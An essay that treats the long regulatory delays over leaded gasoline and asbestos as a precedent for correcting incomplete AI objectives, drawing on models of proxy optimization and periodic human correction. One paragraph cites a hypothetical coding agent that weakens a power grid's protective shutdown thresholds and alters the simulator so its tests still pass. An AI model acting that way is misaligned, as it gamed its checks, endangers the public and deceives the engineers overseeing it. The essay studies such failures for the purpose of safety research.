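# Regulatory delay after emerging harms as a precedent for revising incomplete AI objectives

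## Incomplete objectives and the idea of correcting them later

Regulatory delay is the time between the first credible sign that a product does harm and the point at which rules bring the harm under control. It lasted decades for several of the best-known industrial hazards of the twentieth century, including leaded gasoline, asbestos and a number of long-lived pesticides. Designers of AI systems cannot write down everything people care about when they give a system a goal, and one common answer is to start with an incomplete goal and correct it as problems appear. Societies have long managed industry in much the same way, so the industrial record offers some evidence on how well this approach works and how quickly the corrections have to be made.

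### Proxy objectives and omitted values

Suppose a school district wants educated children but, because education is hard to measure, pays its teachers according to their pupils' scores on a standardized test. High scores are a proxy objective, a measurable goal that someone sets in place of everything people care about. Teachers respond by spending more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, which the test does not measure. Creative problem-solving is the omitted value, something people care about that the proxy objective leaves out. If the district later notices the loss and stops tying pay to scores, or adds project work to the pay formula, it has made an objective revision, a change to the goal or its constraints after finding that an omitted value was suffering.

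The example is an old one in the economics of contracts, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) brought it into the discussion of AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. They compare a system's reward function, the rule that scores its behavior, with a contract between an employer and an employee. Economists and lawyers have accepted for decades that complete contracts usually cannot be written. People cannot foresee every circumstance, drafting takes time and money, and some of what matters is impossible to describe or verify in terms a court could enforce. Designers of reward functions face much the same limits. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the point to language models, whose designers must deal with both the number of possible situations and the difficulty of translating human values into a reward function.

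Parties who expect to learn more later may deliberately leave a contract incomplete and plan to renegotiate it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list planned iteration on rewards as the AI counterpart. They say that whether to release a system now or wait for better information depends on the size and nature of the risks that an incomplete reward creates in the meantime.

### What happens when nobody corrects the objective

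Leaving a value out of an objective matters because an optimizer usually does not leave that value alone. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in 2014 that when a system optimizes a function of n variables and the objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values (the passage is reproduced in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*). In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out the conditions under which this must lead to a bad outcome.

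The model contains a human and a robot in a world with L attributes. The human always prefers more of each attribute, but resources are limited, so past some point raising one means lowering another. The human cannot act directly and instead gives the robot a proxy objective that includes only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. The robot then changes the world step by step to increase the proxy. Any remaining amount of an omitted attribute uses resources that could increase the proxy a little more, so if the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum.

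That trade can be acceptable if the gains are large and the minimum is tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it becomes a bad one under two conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something either impossible or disliked by the person, which is typical where each further unit of an attribute is worth less than the last or requires giving up more of the others. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Then every fixed proxy that leaves something out eventually does more harm than good, whichever attributes it includes and whatever method the robot uses. At first the robot gives up a little of something plentiful for something scarce, but it keeps making the same trade after the plentiful thing has become the scarce one.

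Their worked example is a system that ranks posts or videos for users. The designer cares about ad revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D), and total utility is A + B + C + D. Users' attention and screen space are finite, so the model requires that A² + B² + C² + D² not exceed 100. The feed begins in chronological or random order, with high diversity and well-being. Ad revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality takes some effort, and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designer includes A and B in the proxy and leaves out C and D.

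Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that the feed starts with A and B at 1 and C and D at 7. Each row below uses the full limit of 100.

| Stage | A | B | C | D | Proxy (A + B) | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Up to the midway point, the optimization produces the results the designers hoped for. After that, the proxy keeps rising while the total falls. The last step adds 0.14 to the proxy and destroys the remaining 2 units of diversity and well-being. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of attributes as the proxy, and each time the total eventually fell below its starting value.

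The harm in this small world is milder than in the general theorem. Under a sum-of-squares limit, pushing an omitted attribute below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them, so the total falls no lower than 14.14. A proxy with three of the four attributes would finish at about 17.3, above the start. An incomplete objective becomes ruinous only where an omitted value can fall a long way, and the designer may not know how far it can fall.

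In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a related conclusion about highly capable systems with fixed objectives that score only outcomes. They prove a lower bound on how many bits of information about human preferences a designer must supply to keep the result above a safety threshold. The bound grows as any particular outcome becomes less likely to be attainable, because the designer must then specify a long list of acceptable fallbacks. In one of their examples, a coding agent maintains a power grid's software and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulation tests. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. An engineer who noticed this could patch the reward, but they argue that no engineer can list all such failures beforehand. Their main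 proof makes the strong assumption that the value of each outcome is unrelated to the value of any other, which they relax only in a simplified case. They leave open whether continual updating of the objective would avert catastrophe.

### Correcting the objective at intervals

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have a positive result on updating the proxy. In the interactive version of their model, the person observes the state of the world at regular intervals of length δ, and each time can keep the proxy, replace it, or switch the robot off. Between observations, the robot pursues the last proxy it received.

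Observing the robot does not by itself guarantee the person any gain, because the robot could destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny increase in ad revenue and the proxy would still rise. Against such a robot, the best result the person can guarantee is zero gain, by switching it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the optimizer is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only to raise the proxy, and never by more than the gain requires.

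If the optimizer is efficient, a good choice of proxy exists. It includes the J most sensitive attributes and holds the omitted ones in the formula at their current values. An attribute's sensitivity is the utility that a small increase would add, divided by how much of the resource limit the increase would use. Within some region around the present state, every rise in this proxy is a real improvement. At the start of the table, ad revenue and engagement quality are so scarce that they are seven times as sensitive as diversity and well-being, and the designers' proxy is the right one. At the midway point, all four sensitivities are equal and the total reaches 20, the highest the constraint permits. Beyond that point, diversity and well-being are more sensitive, so optimizing the designers' proxy eventually makes it the wrong one.

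The remaining question is whether the person looks again in time. If the world changes at a speed below ε, then between two observations it can move no further than ε times δ. Improvement is certain for the whole interval if every state within that distance of the present one lies inside the region where the current proxy is still a good guide. The person can string such intervals together until the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive. Since only the product εδ enters the condition, a system that changes the world twice as fast needs observations twice as often. (Putting historical numbers into the condition has to wait for the cases.)

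The guarantee needs a good deal to be true:

- The person sees the whole state of the world, including the attributes that the proxy omits. In the feed example, that includes the community well-being that the designers left out because they could hardly measure it.
- The person knows which attributes matter most at each moment.
- The optimizer wastes nothing.
- The speed of change has a limit, and δ is short enough to suit it.
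- The robot accepts each new objective and does nothing to prevent the person from issuing one.
- There is a single person with settled preferences. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave uncertainty about preferences, limits on human rationality and disagreement among people to later work.

Their equations also assume that damage shows up in the state as soon as it occurs, although some diseases develop slowly. They let a new proxy return the world to an earlier state, which isn't possible once a species is extinct.

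They examine one other remedy, a robot that holds every unmentioned attribute constant. Combined with regular updating and a suitable proxy, this leads to the best attainable state rather than just a better one. They concede that keeping a large and unknown set of attributes constant is hard for any machine.

### Firms, rules and the four delays

Real data on δ are easier to find outside computer science. Milton Friedman gave the classic account of the firm as an optimizer under constraints in *A Friedman doctrine* (1970). He wrote that a corporate executive's job is generally to make as much money as possible for the owners while conforming to the basic rules of society, in law and in ethical custom. In his view, an executive who spends more on reducing pollution than the law or the company's own interest requires is spending other people's money. He rejected on principle the argument that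 such problems are too urgent for the slow course of politics.

One can dispute Friedman's recommendation as ethics and still use it as a rough description of firms. The firm is the optimizer and profit is its proxy objective. Clean air or children's health is an omitted value as long as no rule or price attaches to it. Legislators and regulators take the place of the person in the model, and a new rule that bans, limits or taxes the harmful practice is an objective revision. If firms behave as Friedman recommended, nearly all of the correction has to come through the political process, and the speed of that process sets the interval δ. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw part of the same parallel when they describe a corporation as an artificial agent. They also note a difference, which is that law and custom fill many gaps in a human agent's instructions without anyone having to write a new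 rule. The discussion of this and other objections to the comparison follows the cases.

The most systematic collection of such cases is *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), for which the European Environment Agency asked specialists on fourteen hazards to date the early warnings and trace what people did or failed to do about them. *Twelve late lessons*, the chapter that draws the cases together, reports that the gap between warning and effective action was usually years or decades, and sometimes more than a century. It suggests that asbestos, benzene and PCBs (a family of industrial chemicals) may have gone unmonitored because of an unstated assumption that evidence of any harm would emerge by itself, early enough for corrective action. A plan to release an AI system and revise its objective later depends on the same assumption.

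A single figure for the gap between evidence of harm and regulation doesn't show where the delay occurred. For instance, *Persistent Threats by Persistent Pollutants* puts the gap between convincing evidence of harm from PCBs and the bans at almost half a century, without separating the time scientists took to agree from the time governments took to act. Dividing the gap into four delays separates these periods.

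| Delay | Runs from | Runs to |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition delay | First credible warning | Broad scientific acceptance of the harm |
| Decision delay | Broad acceptance | First binding rule that limits the harm |
| Phase-out delay | First binding rule | Near-complete end of the harmful use |
| Recovery time | End of use | Damage or contamination largely gone, if ever |

The table requires six dates for each historical case: first use, first credible warning, accepted evidence, first binding rule, near-complete end of use, and recovery. The four delays are counted from the first warning because nobody could have acted on a warning before then, but exposure also builds up between first use and that warning.

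*Ecotoxicology in the Context of Biodiversity Loss* (Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci, 2026) divides several wildlife disasters into a first signal, the identification of the cause, regulation and recovery. The collapse of Asia's vultures was among the fastest. Farmers treated cattle with the painkiller diclofenac, and vultures that fed on the carcasses died of kidney failure within days. The decline began in the 1990s, and by early 2002 populations had fallen by more than 95 percent. India, Nepal and Pakistan banned veterinary use in 2006, fairly soon after researchers had established the cause. Separating the stages shows that most of the birds had died before this short decision delay began. The phase-out is still incomplete because illegal use of toxic painkillers continues in some regions. Diclofenac breaks down quickly, but recovery is slow because vultures raise few young.

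All six dates are less certain than a year in a table suggests. A warning may look credible only in hindsight, and the European Environment Agency, which dates the first warning about ozone-destroying gases to 1974, acknowledges that some would point to earlier missed clues. The date of broad acceptance is even less certain because no single event marks it. Binding rules have exact dates, but these differ from country to country. France restricted tributyltin, a paint additive for ships' hulls that made female sea snails grow male organs, in 1982, while the worldwide treaty ban took effect only between 2003 and 2008. Measured from the French rule, the phase-out took more than two decades, but for a country that waited for the treaty, most of those years count as decision delay.

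## Leaded gasoline, from 1922 to the last leaded aircraft fuel

### Engine knock and the choice of lead

In the early 1920s General Motors (GM) sold fewer cars than Ford and hoped to gain ground with a more powerful Cadillac. The car's new engine had a severe knock, in which fuel ignites too early and sets off vibrations that can wreck the engine. On 9 December 1921 chemists at GM's laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, found that adding a few grams of tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, to a gallon of gasoline would stop the knock. The dose cost about a penny. Thomas Midgley, who led the work, later invented CFCs.

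Ethanol was an alternative to lead. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) shows from company papers that GM's researchers had studied ethanol since 1916, and that blends with 10 to 20 percent ethanol suppressed knock as well as lead did. In October 1921 Midgley drove a car to an engineers' meeting on a blend containing 30 percent alcohol and praised the fuel there. His objection was its price. According to *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* (Needleman and Gee), he put alcohol made from farm waste at two dollars a gallon, although Ford later quoted 10 to 20 cents. Leaded fuel looked more profitable, and in 1923 Midgley calculated that it could take a fifth of the gasoline market and earn about $36 million a year.

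Kovarik concludes that GM chose lead for the money. Earlier historians had mostly accepted the industry's claim that no practical alternative existed, but the memos show that its executives knew of at least one. It is harder to tell from the memos whether ethanol could have supplied the whole country at a tolerable price. Some alternatives had problems of their own. Benzene, which refiners also sold as an anti-knock blend, causes cancer. The companies were optimizing for cheap, knock-free power and the profit it brought, and their objective omitted the health of people who lived near traffic.

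### Warnings before the first sale

In October 1922, four months before leaded gasoline went on sale, the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that the fuel would be a "serious menace to the public health". He expected lead dust to hang low over busy streets. The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked GM's chairman whether the company had considered this. Midgley answered that the company had given the question "very serious consideration" but had gathered no experimental data. He said the average street would probably contain too little lead to detect.

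GM then paid the federal Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals. GM and Standard Oil set up the Ethyl Corporation in 1924 to sell the additive, and the study contract gave that company the right to comment on and approve drafts before publication. The Bureau's staff had to write "ethyl" instead of "lead", even in internal letters. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, declined to join the study because he wanted an unbiased one.

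In late October 1924, workers at Standard Oil's plant in Bayway, New Jersey, began to hallucinate and turn violent. Five died within about a week, and Needleman and Gee report severe neurological symptoms in another 35. Needleman and Gee's figures add up to at least 11 deaths across the three plants that made the lead additive, while a summary by Kovarik puts the total at 19 or more. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded gasoline. The Bureau of Mines published the results of its animal tests at almost the same time and called the danger to the public remote. Critics replied that the Bureau had used too few animals for too short a time, in well-ventilated cages where dust could not build up.

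### The conference of 1925

Cumming called industry and health experts to a conference in Washington in May 1925. He had planned to spend two or three days on alternatives, but the meeting closed in less than seven hours without examining them. The industry's speakers argued that the country's progress depended on leaded fuel, and Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation called the additive an "apparent gift of God". The speakers also argued that all innovation carries risk, that the dead workers had been careless and that conditions in a street were nothing like those in a factory.

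Several health experts wanted the seller to prove safety before sales continued. Alice Hamilton, the country's leading authority on lead, pointed out that a manager can control conditions inside a factory but nobody can control them across a whole country. People now remember the meeting for Henderson's forecast that conditions would worsen so gradually, and lead poisoning would "come on so insidiously", that nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline before the public and the government noticed.

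Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, disagreed because he thought 27 months of public sales would have been long enough for any poisonings to come to light. (Few people knew that he was also a paid consultant to Ethyl.) His argument works for a poison that acts within months, but the experts were concerned that lead accumulates.

Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of medical experts investigated. In seven months the committee studied 252 garage attendants, drivers and factory workers, and in January 1926 it reported "no good grounds" for a ban, provided that regulations controlled distribution and use. It relied on an industry engine test to assess exposure in the street. In that test 70 percent of the lead seemed to stay in the engine, and one member estimated from this that traffic would add about 0.02 micrograms of lead to each cubic meter of air. In 1977 the air of Philadelphia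 held 1.3 to 1.6 micrograms, more than sixty times as much. Other sources of lead and fifty years of growth in traffic explain part of the gap, but the engine test also had an obvious flaw, since lead could not keep accumulating in an engine indefinitely.

The committee knew its evidence was limited. It wrote that wider use might create very different conditions, that longer exposure might lead to chronic disease, and that the government should pay for long-term studies. Its approval therefore came with a plan for further study, much like a decision to release an AI system with an incomplete objective and correct it later. The Public Health Service never did the studies. It recommended rather than required a limit of 3 cubic centimeters of tetraethyl lead per gallon, which Ethyl accepted voluntarily. By the mid-1930s at least 70 percent of American gasoline contained lead, and in 1936 the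 Federal Trade Commission ordered a competitor to stop telling customers that leaded gasoline was dangerous.

### Kehoe's standard of proof

For about forty years Ethyl and GM paid for all research on tetraethyl lead. Most of it came from Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist at the University of Cincinnati who was also Ethyl's medical director and the head of a laboratory that Ethyl, DuPont and GM had founded with $130,000.

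Kehoe began by comparing workers who handled tetraethyl lead with others in the same plant who did not. He found lead in both groups and inferred that the body naturally contains some. Critics at the 1925 conference objected that fumes reached everybody in the building, including the "unexposed" men. Kehoe eventually conceded the point and looked for a better comparison in a farming village outside Mexico City. The villagers' food, utensils and excreta also contained lead, and for the rest of his career he cited these findings as proof that lead in the body was natural.

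On this basis he held that people naturally absorb lead, that the body has ways of coping with it, that it does no harm below a certain threshold, and that the public was far below that threshold. In experiments lasting months or years, he had volunteers eat or breathe measured amounts of lead. He put the threshold at 80 micrograms per deciliter of blood for adults and 60 for children, the levels at which a doctor would notice symptoms.

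That choice decided what would count as evidence. A child with convulsions counted as a case of lead poisoning, while a child who learned to read a little more slowly did not, and nobody was looking for such children. Anyone who suspected harm at lower levels had to prove it without funding, against a laboratory that could always answer that its own work had found none. The model of correction at intervals assumes that the person in charge can see the omitted value, but here the only measurements came from the companies selling the product. (How far such arrangements explain delay across industries is the subject of a later section.)

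In 1930, a British government committee also took advice from Kehoe and Cumming, and found no risk even to traffic police.

### Patterson and the meaning of "normal"

The challenge came from geology, where Clair Patterson of the California Institute of Technology was measuring lead in rocks and meteorites to work out the age of the Earth. Lead from the air, water, clothing and his own hair kept contaminating his samples, and he had to develop unusually strict methods to keep it out. He then used the same methods to investigate where the lead came from, sampling deep-sea tuna, mummies older than the Iron Age and dated layers of Greenland ice.

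In a 1965 article Patterson argued that modern people were severely contaminated with lead. He and his colleagues estimated that they carried about 600 times as much as their pre-industrial ancestors. The average level in a population was therefore only typical, he wrote, and scientists should keep the word "natural" for levels from before human contamination. This undid Kehoe's reasoning, because if everyone carries hundreds of times the natural amount, Mexican farmers are a contaminated comparison group, and finding little difference between them and factory workers cannot show that either group is safe. Later estimates agree with Patterson on the scale. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* gives a pre-industrial blood level of 0.016 micrograms per deciliter, about a thousandth of the average for American children in the mid-1970s.

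Kehoe refereed the article, called Patterson "woefully ignorant" of biology, and recommended publication so that others could demolish the argument. Patterson lost research contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute. In 1966 both men testified before a Senate subcommittee. Kehoe said the evidence against any present hazard was better than ever. Patterson replied that nature moved about 10,000 tonnes of lead a year while industry and traffic released millions, and he criticized health agencies for relying on the industry's data.

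Patterson had measured contamination, and he inferred that such a large excess of lead must do damage, especially to the brain. He turned out to be right, but his samples could not show what lead did to a child who seemed healthy.

### Needleman and the milk teeth

Herbert Needleman answered that question in 1979, with public money that had only become available after 1970. His team collected milk teeth from more than 2,000 schoolchildren, none of whom had clinical lead poisoning. Teeth store lead, whereas blood mainly reflects recent exposure. The team compared the lead in the teeth with the children's IQ scores, results on language and hearing tests, and behavior in class. Children with more lead did worse, even after the team allowed for differences such as family background. Needleman and Gee put the average loss at about 5 IQ points.

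The 5-point IQ loss that the lead industry dismissed as small may be small for one child, but across a population it greatly changes the share of very low and very high scores, because IQ scores follow a bell curve. With an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about 2.3 percent of children score below 70 and the same share score above 130. If the average drops to 95, 4.8 percent score below 70 and 1.0 percent score above 130.

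A comparison like this can't prove cause by itself, because poorer children often have both more lead and lower scores for other reasons. But the result has held up well. *Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children* (Strayhorn and Strayhorn, 2012) cites a 1990 analysis that combined twelve later studies and found the same effect. Needleman co-wrote that analysis and a later one that pooled the records of seven groups of children in several countries. The later analysis linked a rise in blood lead from below 1 to 10 micrograms per deciliter with a loss of about 6 points. The next 10 micrograms did less damage. Kehoe had expected the reverse, with harm only at high levels. In 1982 an industry-linked scientist accused Needleman of manipulating his data, and a federal inquiry followed in 1991. Reviewers upheld his work both times.

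### The phase-down

By 1979 the United States was already taking lead out of gasoline, initially to protect catalytic converters. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required a 90 percent cut in three exhaust pollutants other than lead. GM, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, planned to comply with catalytic converters, but lead ruins the platinum inside them. New cars therefore needed unleaded fuel from about 1975, regardless of lead's effects on children. Medical staff at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) feared that lead would return if someone found a substitute for platinum, and they pressed for a separate rule on health grounds.

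The EPA issued that rule in December 1973, when the average gallon held 2.2 grams of lead. It required refiners to cut this to 1.7 grams in 1975 and 0.5 by 1979. Ethyl and DuPont sued, and in 1974 a panel of judges threw the rule out as "arbitrary and capricious". The full appeals court restored it in 1976, holding that the Act was precautionary, so the EPA could act without proof of actual harm. This was an early legal use of what people now call the precautionary principle, that lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone action against serious harm. Kovarik adds that none of the lawyers knew about the debate of the 1920s. The limit fell to 0.1 grams in 1986, and a ban on leaded fuel for road vehicles took effect on 1 January 1996.

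Germany moved faster, limiting lead to 0.4 grams per liter in 1972 and 0.15 in 1976, at a cost that later looked insignificant. Britain, home to Europe's largest plant for making lead additives, decided on a slower reduction in 1971 and then postponed it. British officials kept asking expert committees whether anyone had proved obvious harm, which is close to the standard Kehoe had set. In the early 1980s, a British public campaign happened to coincide with German worries about dying forests, which led to calls for catalytic converters. These needed unleaded fuel, and European governments agreed to introduce it. The policy scholar Nigel Haigh, whose account Needleman and Gee include, wondered what would have happened if someone had invented a converter that tolerated lead.

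Blood lead levels fell quickly as lead was removed from gasoline. Between 1976 and 1980, the amount of lead in American gasoline halved and the average blood lead level fell by 37 percent. The average child's level was 13.7 micrograms per deciliter in 1976, 3.2 in 1991 and 2.0 in 2000. Bans on lead in food-can solder and household paint contributed, but the decline closely followed the reduction of lead in gasoline, and other countries saw similar drops when they removed lead from fuel.

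Much of the world took longer to ban leaded gasoline. Drivers in 117 countries could still buy it in 2002, according to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), which then led a campaign against it. In 2010 Innospec, the last maker of tetraethyl lead, pleaded guilty to bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep buying the chemical. Algeria's filling stations were the last to stop selling leaded gasoline, in July 2021. UNEP cites estimates that the bans save 1.2 million lives and $2.4 trillion a year and prevent 58 million crimes. The crime figure deserves particular caution because the evidence varies widely with the method used. Hall (2013), in *Did the elimination of lead from petrol reduce crime in the USA*, found that comparisons of national or state trends attribute more than half of the variation in crime to lead, whereas studies that follow individual people typically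 attribute less than 1 percent to it.

### The fuel still in use

Small piston-engine aircraft in the United States still burn leaded fuel, mostly a grade called 100LL, for "low lead". The EPA has found that lead emissions from these aircraft endanger public health. In 2024 Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration to help end the use of leaded aviation fuel by the end of 2030, or 2032 in Alaska, while keeping the fleet safe to operate.

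The FAA's *Transition Plan to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026), published in July, keeps both dates. It also lists open questions, including which fuels will replace 100LL, what they will cost aircraft owners and whether pilots can mix them. Three candidates are at different stages of approval. *Final Unleaded Avgas Transition Plan Is Here* (Ryan, 2026) reports that no developer supports mixing its product with a competitor's unleaded fuel, so the country could split into regional markets and pilots could fill up with the wrong fuel. Each aircraft will need at least a new placard, revised operating information and a logbook entry, and some will need new parts. The FAA expects to set firm schedules for the national and Alaskan changeovers in late 2027. Its deputy administrator called the transition schedule aggressive (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Plans Updated Unleaded Avgas Roadmap*).

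These engineering problems matter because a fuel that fails in flight can kill people immediately. But even when an airport offers a substitute, pilots may not buy it. Walsh (2026) reports in *San Diego Airport Tops U.S. in Leaded Avgas Sales* that one San Diego airport sold more than a million gallons of leaded fuel over two years while also offering unleaded fuel.

### Counting the loss in IQ points

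*Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimates that Americans alive in 2015 had lost a total of 824 million IQ points to childhood lead exposure, an average of 2.6 per person. The estimated loss was largest for people born between 1966 and 1970, at an average of 5.9 points each, or about 123 million points across 20.8 million people.

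The calculation starts from blood tests of 11,616 young children in national surveys between 1976 and 2016. No comparable surveys exist for earlier years, so the researchers worked out how children's blood lead varied with national sales of leaded gasoline from 1976 to 1993, then used earlier sales figures to estimate blood lead back to 1940. They sorted everyone into seven bands of childhood exposure, multiplied the number of people in each band by the IQ loss associated with it in earlier studies, and added the results.

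The main weakness is that the worst-affected people were born before the surveys began, so their exposure had to be predicted. The prediction assumes that blood lead rose with gasoline sales in the same way as it later fell. By the late 1970s, however, city soil held decades of lead fallout, which may have raised blood levels independently of that year's sales. If so, the method could overstate exposure in the earlier decades. McFarland and colleagues answer with evidence from several countries that the rise and fall were about equally steep. The method could also understate exposure, because it may miss severe exposure from old paint and pipes, and because blood tests do not capture all the lead that builds up over a childhood.

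The total also covers lead from every source. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* (Ritter, 2026) attributes all of it to leaded gasoline. The blood tests cannot establish that, although gasoline was the main source for most of the period. The published figure has nine digits, but only the first one or two deserve much weight.

### What recovered and what did not

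Lead levels in city air and children's blood fell within a few years of the first cuts in gasoline lead. In Philadelphia, the lead in the air fell by roughly three quarters between 1977 and 1980. Children born later were exposed to far less lead, and by one estimate the decline in blood lead raised the population's average IQ by 5 to 6 points.

That gain goes mostly to later generations. The effects on people exposed as children largely persist and sometimes worsen with age. McFarland and colleagues expect the total loss to shrink to 709 million points by 2030, but only because some of those affected will have died.

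Lead does not break down, so the lead that exhaust left in city soil will stay there for centuries. Dust from that soil still reaches children, as does dust from old paint, which is now a dominant source of exposure in the United States.

### The dates of the case

The table gives US dates except where it says otherwise.

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| First credible warning | October 1922 |
| First use | February 1923 |
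| Accepted evidence of harm at everyday levels | 1979, or 1990 on a stricter reading |
| First lasting binding rule | December 1973 |
| Near-complete end of use on roads | 1996; worldwide 2021 |
| End of use in aircraft | Target of 2030; Alaska 2032 |
| Recovery | Air and blood: years to about two decades; exposed adults: none; soil: centuries |

With 1979 as the date of acceptance, the recognition delay was 57 years. The decision delay was about minus 6 years, because the EPA acted before scientists broadly agreed that everyday levels of lead were harmful. The phase-out delay was a little over 22 years on American roads, or nearly 48 years counting from the US rule to Algeria's phase-out. The date of acceptance is debatable, but it does not affect the time from the first warning to the first lasting rule, which was 51 years.

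## Asbestos and diseases that appear decades after exposure

When refiners cut the lead in gasoline, children's blood lead fell within a few years. Asbestos diseases decline much more slowly after exposure falls because they have a long latency, the time between first exposure and illness. People in Britain are still dying from asbestos dust they breathed before 1980.

### Why industry wanted asbestos

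Asbestos is the commercial name for a group of silicate minerals that split into fine fibers. Scientific American's *Asbestos Revisited* (1997) lists softness, flexibility and resistance to fire among its appealing properties. Workers could spin and weave it much like cotton, and the cloth withstood heat and acids. Large-scale mining of chrysotile, or white asbestos, began in Canada in 1879, and within twenty years manufacturers had developed more than 100 asbestos products. Mines in South Africa, Australia and elsewhere later produced crocidolite (blue) and amosite (brown).

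Some benefits of asbestos were real, such as the energy saved by boiler insulation and the lives saved by brake linings. One writer claimed in 1919 that the mineral could have prevented 95 percent of the 2,216 deaths in theater fires during the 1870s and 1880s. As late as 1967, *The Lancet* argued that asbestos could save more lives than it could possibly endanger. Gee and Greenberg reply in *Asbestos* that the journal grossly underestimated the deaths and gave little evidence that the material was irreplaceable. Many American oil refineries had used mineral wool instead in the 1940s and 1950s. Asbestos stayed cheap partly because its price did not include the cost of the disease, and the industry's cartels worked to slow the spread of substitutes.

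### How the fibers cause disease

A strand of asbestos as thick as a human hair contains about two million fibers. Cutting or rubbing the strand releases them, and the finest float in the air and travel deep into the lungs.

In asbestosis, scar tissue grows between the lung's air cells wherever the dust settles. Older scars contract while new ones form, gradually constricting the working tissue. Healthy lungs have a large reserve, so a worker notices breathlessness only after losing most of this reserve, when the scarring is already permanent.

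Asbestos also causes lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that usually kills within a year of the first symptoms. Researchers have not fully explained how asbestos fibers cause cancer. The fibers' shape and durability appear to matter, since some synthetic fibers that are equally long, thin and durable also cause cancer.

| Disease | Typical exposure | Time from first exposure |
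|---|---|---|
| Asbestosis | Heavy, often ten years or more | 7 to 25 years in the factories of the 1920s; now typically several decades |
| Lung cancer | Often ten years or more | 20 to 25 years |
| Mesothelioma | Sometimes only a few months | About 40 years on average |

### Warnings from the factory floor

Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first female factory inspectors, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. A medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and found sharp, glass-like particles. Deane wrote that people overlook such injuries because every unhealthy trade has some old workers who seem to thrive, and that only reliable death statistics could provide convincing proof of the harm. Gee met the same problem as a union safety adviser in the 1980s. Asbestos workers told him about all the healthy retired colleagues who came to the annual pensioners'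 party, but this left out the colleagues who had died young.

In 1899 a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker with diseased lungs. The man said he was the only survivor of the ten people in his workroom when he started. Murray described the case to a government committee in 1906, but added that factories now took considerable trouble to control dust, so the disease was less likely than before. Nobody checked the nine deaths, and the committee left asbestos out of its list of industrial diseases. Also in 1906, a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work. By 1918, American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

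British officials ordered a full survey only after a 1928 case in which doctors could rule out tuberculosis and other dusts as causes of a worker's scarred lungs. *Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs and Dust Suppression* (Merewether and Price, 1930) describes medical examinations of 363 workers who handled nearly pure asbestos.

| Years in the industry | Workers examined | With asbestosis | Share |
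|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 89 | 0 | 0% |
| 5–9 | 141 | 36 | 26% |
| 10–14 | 84 | 27 | 32% |
| 15–19 | 28 | 15 | 54% |
| 20 or more | 21 | 17 | 81% |

(Gee and Greenberg give the last figure as 66 percent, which does not match the original counts.)

Merewether and Price deliberately chose many long-serving workers to examine, and estimated that slightly under one in eight of all workers in these jobs had asbestosis. That share was low largely because the industry was growing so fast. More than three-fifths of the workers in the factories they counted had started less than five years earlier, and none of the newcomers they examined had definite asbestosis. They also examined almost nobody who was off work, so they missed people who had already left because of illness.

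Merewether and Price argued in 1930 that less dust would delay asbestosis, and their figures supported this. Among people with 10 to 14 years' service, 7 percent of spinners and others in less dusty jobs had the disease, compared with 49 percent of those in dustier jobs. They expected energetic dust control to reduce the disease greatly within about a decade. In 1931 Britain introduced the world's first asbestos regulations, which covered dust control, medical checks and compensation.

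### The cancers

Doctors in several countries reported lung cancer in asbestos workers during the 1930s, and Germany made it a compensable disease in 1943. The British manufacturer Turner Brothers had carried out three internal inquiries and found nothing, although its company doctor admitted that he knew no statistics. In 1953 the company asked Richard Doll, an independent epidemiologist, to investigate.

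Doll followed 113 men who had worked for at least 20 years where they might breathe asbestos, and compared their deaths with the number expected from death rates for all men. According to *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer*, he found 39 deaths where 15.4 were expected, including 11 from lung cancer where 0.8 were expected. The group was small, but chance was very unlikely to produce so large a difference. Smoking alone could not explain it, because the comparison population included many smokers. Turner Brothers' directors tried to suppress the study, which Doll published in 1955. A later study found that asbestos alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by 5, smoking alone by 10, and the two together by more than 50.

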